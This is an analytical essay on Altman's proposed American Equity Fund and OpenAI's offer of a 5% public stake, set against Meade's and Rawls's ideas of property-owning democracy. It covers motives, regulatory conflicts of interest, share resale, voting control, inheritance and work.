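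OpenAI could have tried the idea without waiting for Congress. If it had set aside 2.5% of its shares for citizens each year for five years, citizens would now own about 12% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion. A reasonable defence for not doing so is that a company acting alone would find it harder to raise money than rivals that kept all their shares. OpenAI's wish for other AI companies to give similar stakes fits that explanation. Its non-profit foundation owns a large part of the company, but it gives money to causes it selects and does not pay citizens.

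### Why OpenAI would give shares away

OpenAI's stated reason is that the public should share in the gains from AI. In its April paper, the company acknowledges a risk that those gains will "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" and that workers will become more productive without benefiting.

Critics suspect other motives. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that Altman made the offer to prevent a public backlash and "curry favor with the Trump administration". *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the April paper appeared as OpenAI faced growing competition and prepared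 to sell shares to the public. The timing of the 5% offer also looks bad, because the offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

This evidence is circumstantial, and Altman has argued for some form of public ownership since 2017, long before the government was holding up OpenAI's releases. But he used to propose a tax that every large company would pay at the same rate, and he is now offering a gift. A gift earns a company gratitude that a uniform tax would not, particularly when the company negotiates it with the administration that can delay its products.

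The government would also become a part-owner of companies it regulates. Axios pointed out that the government would then have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Trump has talked about voluntary stakes in several AI companies, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake of that size would give the government a reason to help such companies grow. The 21% tax on corporate profits arguably gives it such a reason already, but a company without profits doesn't pay that tax, while the value of a stake in it could fall on the day a regulator blocks a product.

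Altman's 2021 plan has the same weakness on a larger scale, because he wanted every voter to gain when share prices rose. He acknowledged in a parenthesis that strong government leadership would have to balance the desire for higher share prices against the environment and human rights. Sanders's bill also has this problem. Its commission must promote public safety, but if it slowed AI development and the companies lost a fifth of their value, everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $200.

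How money from a 5% stake would reach people is still unsettled. Semafor reported in June that Bessent favoured putting shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as investment accounts for children, so Bessent's version would benefit the group that Altman's plan leaves out and give adults nothing directly. A sovereign wealth fund would need a rule for paying people. Income from the government's shareholdings now goes back to the government with no set purpose, and an article in Fortune (2026) found no rule or programme that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work or pay because of AI.

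## Whether the fund would create a property-owning democracy

When Korinek asked at the GovAI seminar how to share the gains from AI, Altman answered, "Make everybody an owner." The British economist James Meade, who was worried about automation, had reached much the same conclusion in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He wanted a property-owning democracy, a market economy in which most people hold a fair amount of productive property, so that no small group controls the economy or politics. The American philosopher John Rawls later made the idea more demanding. Altman mentioned neither of them in his essay. His fund would achieve much of what Meade wanted, but it leaves out much of what Rawls added.

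### Meade on automation

In a market economy, employers use wages to judge how plentiful labour is, and most people live on them. If machines do most of the work, hiring one more person adds little to output, so the wage at which everyone can find a job may be very low even in a rich country. Meade feared a society with a few immensely rich owners and a mass of poor people competing to be their butlers and kitchen maids.

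He gave a formula for the share of personal income that goes to a rich group:

group's share of all income = *p*(1 − *q*) + *l* × *q*

Here *q* is the fraction of income that comes from work, *p* is the group's share of income from property, and *l* is its share of earnings. By Meade's rough estimates for Britain in 1959, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received 66% of property income but only 17% of earnings. With 85% of income coming from work, they received 24% of the total. If automation cut work's share of income to 75%, they would receive 29%. At 50%, a case Meade did not calculate, they would receive about 42%, even though neither property nor pay had become more unequal.

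Meade first considered two other remedies. A high minimum wage would put some people out of work. Taxing the rich to top up the incomes of the poor would avoid that, but tax rates might have to be so high that people worked and invested less. The poor would also still own nothing. Ownership mattered to Meade because someone with savings can quit a bad job, while someone without them must keep satisfying an employer or a welfare office.

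He therefore wanted to spread property itself. His main tools included a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the total a person had received over a lifetime, and a yearly tax on wealth, with higher rates for larger fortunes. The state would use the revenue from the wealth tax to pay off its debt or buy investments. He also wanted better education, employee share schemes and help for council tenants to buy their homes. His programme ended with a eugenic proposal to lower birth rates among people with low earning capacity, which has no counterpart in Altman's plan.

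### Why Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism

Rawls gave his fullest account of property-owning democracy in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He judged economic systems by two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties and requires that wealth not determine political influence. The second allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and equally talented and willing people have the same prospects whatever class they were born into.

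Rawls objected to welfare-state capitalism, which leaves ownership concentrated and helps the poor afterwards through transfers. Many readers had assumed that a generous welfare state would satisfy his principles, a misunderstanding he said he had helped to cause, according to a review of the essay collection *Property-Owning Democracy*. O'Neill sets out Rawls's reasons in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*. Under this system, a few owners still control the economy and much of politics, and the state does too little to equalise opportunity. The poor get a guaranteed minimum, but no rule requires the inequalities above it to work in their favour.

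Rawls wanted people to have capital and skills from the start, instead of relying on help after they had lost out. O'Neill divides the necessary policies into three groups: spreading productive capital widely, taxing inheritances and large gifts, and keeping private wealth from corrupting politics.

O'Neill finds some of Rawls's arguments against the welfare state stronger than others. A welfare state could limit campaign spending and fund political parties publicly, so economic power need not become political power. But transfers would do little about power inside the economy. If a small elite made every decision about investment and production, the government could tax its members until all incomes were equal, and they would still decide what jobs everyone else did. If O'Neill is right, people need some control over companies as well as income from them.

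### What the fund would spread

The American Equity Fund would hand out capital as well as income. If the full share tax had run for ten years and large companies were worth the $85 trillion in Altman's forecast, a citizen who had kept every share would own about $76,000 worth, enough for some of the independence Meade had in mind. Those savings would also be more secure than a promise of future cheques, because Congress could cancel the next payment more easily than it could take back shares people already owned.

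The fund would also repeat the transfer every year. O'Neill discusses a plan by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give each young adult a single grant of $80,000, paid for by heavy inheritance taxes. He notes that ownership could become concentrated again afterwards. Someone who lost the grant in a failed business would not get another, whereas Altman's fund would give that person new shares the following year.

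Meade had another reason to prefer yearly taxes to a one-off levy, such as the one Sanders now proposes for AI companies. Owners who expect a second levy have less incentive to build up capital. They will believe the levy won't be repeated only if it takes so much that the government needs no more, and a levy that large is very hard to carry out.

Meade also asked why some fortunes outgrow others. His formula was

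yearly growth rate of a fortune = *S*(*E* + *VK*) / *K*

where *K* is the fortune, *V* is the rate of return on it, *E* is the owner's earnings and *S* is the fraction of income the owner saves. He cited strong evidence that the rich in Britain earned a higher *V*, probably because they had better advice and could spread their risks. The fund would narrow that gap by giving everyone shares in the same large companies.

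The fund's tax would also reduce the annual return on shares by about 2.5 percentage points. If an heir with no earnings made 8% a year on shares before the tax and saved three quarters of the return, the fortune would grow by 6% a year without the tax and by about 4.1% with it. If the total value of companies grew by 5% a year, the heir would own a growing fraction of it without the tax but a shrinking fraction with it. An heir who saved the whole return would still own a slowly growing fraction under the tax, because the fortune would grow by 5.5% a year.

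### Shares instead of cash

Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* calls Altman's plan a redistributive universal basic income. That description fits the cash from the land tax, but more than 60% of the payment in Altman's forecast would be in shares. At the GovAI seminar, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked what difference it would make to give people shares instead of taxing capital and paying them an income.

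Gale thought the fund would make little difference in the short term. But he expected people to save shares more readily than cash, so over ten or twenty years many households that own nothing could build up some wealth. Altman talked about how ownership affects attitudes. He said that if Amazon's share price rose by 25%, people who had been given $3,000 would ask why Jeff Bezos needs to get richer, while people who had been given an Amazon share would be delighted because they gained too. He compared this to how Silicon Valley companies win their employees' commitment by paying them partly in stock.

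Gale's argument is the better one, although he offered it only as an impression. Anyone who received $3,000 could buy the Amazon share, so the form of payment matters mainly because people tend to keep what they are given. Altman's example also depends on the price rising. Amazon's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year of the seminar, and a citizen who had received one that January might well have preferred the cash. The comparison with Silicon Valley is also weak, because an engineer can help the company succeed, while a citizen would receive only one ten-billionth of the companies in the fund each year.

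### When people sell their shares

Altman proposed banning people from selling their future payments so that wealth would stay fairly distributed. The same reasoning applies to shares they have already received, but he did not restrict the sale of those. People who are behind on rent will sell, and the most likely buyers are people who already have savings.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose companies hand over 2.5% of their shares every year, and citizens sell a fraction *s* of all the fund shares they hold, including the new ones. If the buyers are people who already own shares, the part of the companies that citizens hold through the fund approaches

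0.025(1 − *s*) / [1 − 0.975(1 − *s*)]

If nobody ever sold, the share of company stock that citizens hold from the fund would eventually approach 100%. If they sold 5% of their holdings each year, it would never exceed 32%. The limit would be 18% if they sold 10% a year, and 9% if they sold 20%. Sellers would still get the money, but most of the ownership would stay with existing investors.

In *A Future for Socialism* (1994), the economist John Roemer designed a system to prevent this. Every young adult would receive the same number of coupons, a separate currency that could buy only company shares, mainly through mutual funds. Nobody could buy shares with ordinary money or sell them for it. People could exchange one holding for another and would collect their dividends in cash, but when they died their holdings would return to the state. The rich therefore could not buy out the poor, and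 nobody could inherit a controlling stake.

Altman could not adopt the whole system without abolishing the stock market on which his plan relies, because start-ups raise money by selling shares and his tax is based on market prices. He could instead ban the sale of just the fund's shares, perhaps until retirement. The poorest citizens would then have dividends and about $425 a month in cash, but could not sell their shares in an emergency. A waiting period of a few years, with exceptions for illness or buying a home, might be a reasonable compromise, but it would only slow the return to concentrated ownership.

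### Large fortunes and public services

Altman promised "a ceiling for no one" and said nothing about inheritance. The share tax would have some of the effect of an inheritance tax, since it would dilute an untouched holding by 53% over 30 years. But it would treat an heir and a successful saver alike, while Meade designed his inheritance tax not to tax what people had earned themselves.

Rawls might accept a trillionaire's fortune if allowing it raised the incomes of the poorest, since it could then satisfy his requirement that inequalities benefit the worst-off. He would still want to stop the trillionaire from buying political influence or passing on a large advantage to their children, and Altman proposed no rules to prevent either.

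Altman also expected people to spend their payments on things such as education and health care. He thought this would put downward pressure on costs in "government-funded industries" as more people chose their own services. He did not call for closing public schools or ending Medicare, but equal payments would be a poor substitute for them because people's needs differ. A sum that easily covers a healthy 25-year-old's medical bills would cover little of a cancer patient's. If the payments replaced public schools, parents would have to cover schooling from their own share, since children would receive nothing.

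Meade meant most of his measures to supplement the welfare state, and O'Neill notes that Rawls was committed to universal health care. Meade and Rawls also wanted the state to spread skills through education. A fund that starts paying people at 18 comes too late for much of that education.

### Who would vote the shares

Altman did not specify what kind of shares companies would hand over, but this would determine whether citizens gained any control. For example, a founder who owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 53% of the votes if all other shares have one vote. If the company pays the tax in one-vote shares, the founder loses that majority with the fourth yearly payment. If it pays in non-voting shares, the founder keeps the majority indefinitely, and the public could own half the company without any say in running it.

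Citizens would struggle to use their votes even if they had them. One year's payment would include about $100 worth of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, too little to give anyone much reason to study the candidates for its board. Meade expected investment trusts and insurance companies to pool small holdings and leave the choice of investments to specialists. Rawls's version of property-owning democracy, as O'Neill describes it, gives citizens control over productive capital and perhaps over their own working conditions. Someone else could vote on citizens' behalf, but would then hold the power. Sanders would give that power to a federal commission, while OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund would itself hold the shares.

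Zoe Cremer, an audience member at the GovAI seminar, asked whether distributing decision-making would be better than distributing ownership. She cited a proposal by Landemore and Tang for distributed decision-making and suggested that both approaches can give control to the people who bear the risks. Altman replied that the world needs both. He did not want everyone on earth to vote on every use of AI, but he thought people should have power within a constitution that sets limits on it.

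That would be a large addition to his 2021 plan, and shareholder votes could not replace it. Someone with a thousand times as many shares normally has a thousand times as many votes. Children and people in other countries, whose lives AI will also change, would get no votes from the fund.

### Whether power has to come first

Ezra Klein, a New York Times journalist, questioned Altman about politics in June 2021. Klein summarized the problem as whether people gaining so much wealth and power would agree to more taxation or fight it (quoted in Bownds, 2021, *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power*).

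Altman argued in the interview, transcribed in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, that giving people shares transfers some power as well as money. Klein answered that supporters of the tax would need power before they could pass it. He thought the politics had to be in place before the technology arrived, because if AI enriched its owners first, they could use their wealth to defend their position. Altman said this was far outside his expertise and asked Klein what it would take, but Klein didn't know either.

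Altman offered OpenAI's structure as a model. The company had capped its investors' returns and decided in advance how the public would benefit once returns reached the cap. "The ink is dry on that," he said. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, which supports Klein's point, since a company can remove limits it sets for itself.

The two also disagreed about trillionaires. Altman would love to have them, provided they paid a lot of tax. Klein thought a trillion dollars was too much power for one person, and told Altman that policy reflects the power that already exists. Altman conceded that "if there is a big bug in my thinking, this is likely it". Under his plan, someone with $1 trillion in large companies would lose about $25 billion to dilution in the first year and have $975 billion left.

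His essay contains a partial answer. Altman expected the fund to be enormously popular and wanted small payments to start soon. Voters who already received a few hundred dollars a year would have those payments to defend when the fortunes grew larger. This is a good reason to start early, but Congress would still have to pass the first tax over the objections of the people who would pay it. The limits on political spending that O'Neill discusses would help, though largely the same people would oppose them.

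### Work and contribution

The economist Daniel Susskind raised a different worry at the GovAI seminar, about social solidarity. He thinks it depends on a feeling that everyone is contributing their share through work and taxes. If everyone receives an income or a stake in the economy, some people may benefit without contributing, and others may resent them.

Altman strongly agreed that this was a problem and said a basic income was only half the solution. He hoped people would use AI to create art, games and useful things for one another, and that large numbers of people would help train AI and decide what values it should have. The fund would not organise any of this. Gale replied that studies of basic income suggest it reduces work only slightly, and he favoured adding a wage subsidy to draw people into jobs. That eases the fear that everyone would stop working, but Susskind was also asking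 how people who work would regard those who don't.

Rawls shared some of Susskind's concern, because he thought citizens owed one another a fair contribution. In the *Restatement*, he suggested counting leisure among the goods that a just society distributes. If the standard working day is eight hours, someone who chooses not to work has eight extra hours of leisure. Rawls treated those hours as equal in value to what the worst-off full-time worker receives, so the state would owe the person who doesn't work nothing more. He said that people who surf all day must somehow support themselves, whereas Altman's fund would pay them as much as everyone else.

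But wealthy heirs can already live on dividends and surf all day, and the fund would give everyone else a small part of that freedom. Rawls's rule is also most convincing when the surfer could be doing something useful. If AI does as much as Altman expects, many jobs will create little economic value, so someone who turns one down will deprive other people of very little.

Meade looked forward to work becoming "rather more a matter of personal choice". Employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant work, and people who preferred to paint, act or write could do so on a lower income without starving. Altman's $13,500 a year would not give most Americans that much choice unless living costs fell as sharply as he predicts, so in its early years the fund would mostly allow people to work somewhat less or take longer to find a job.
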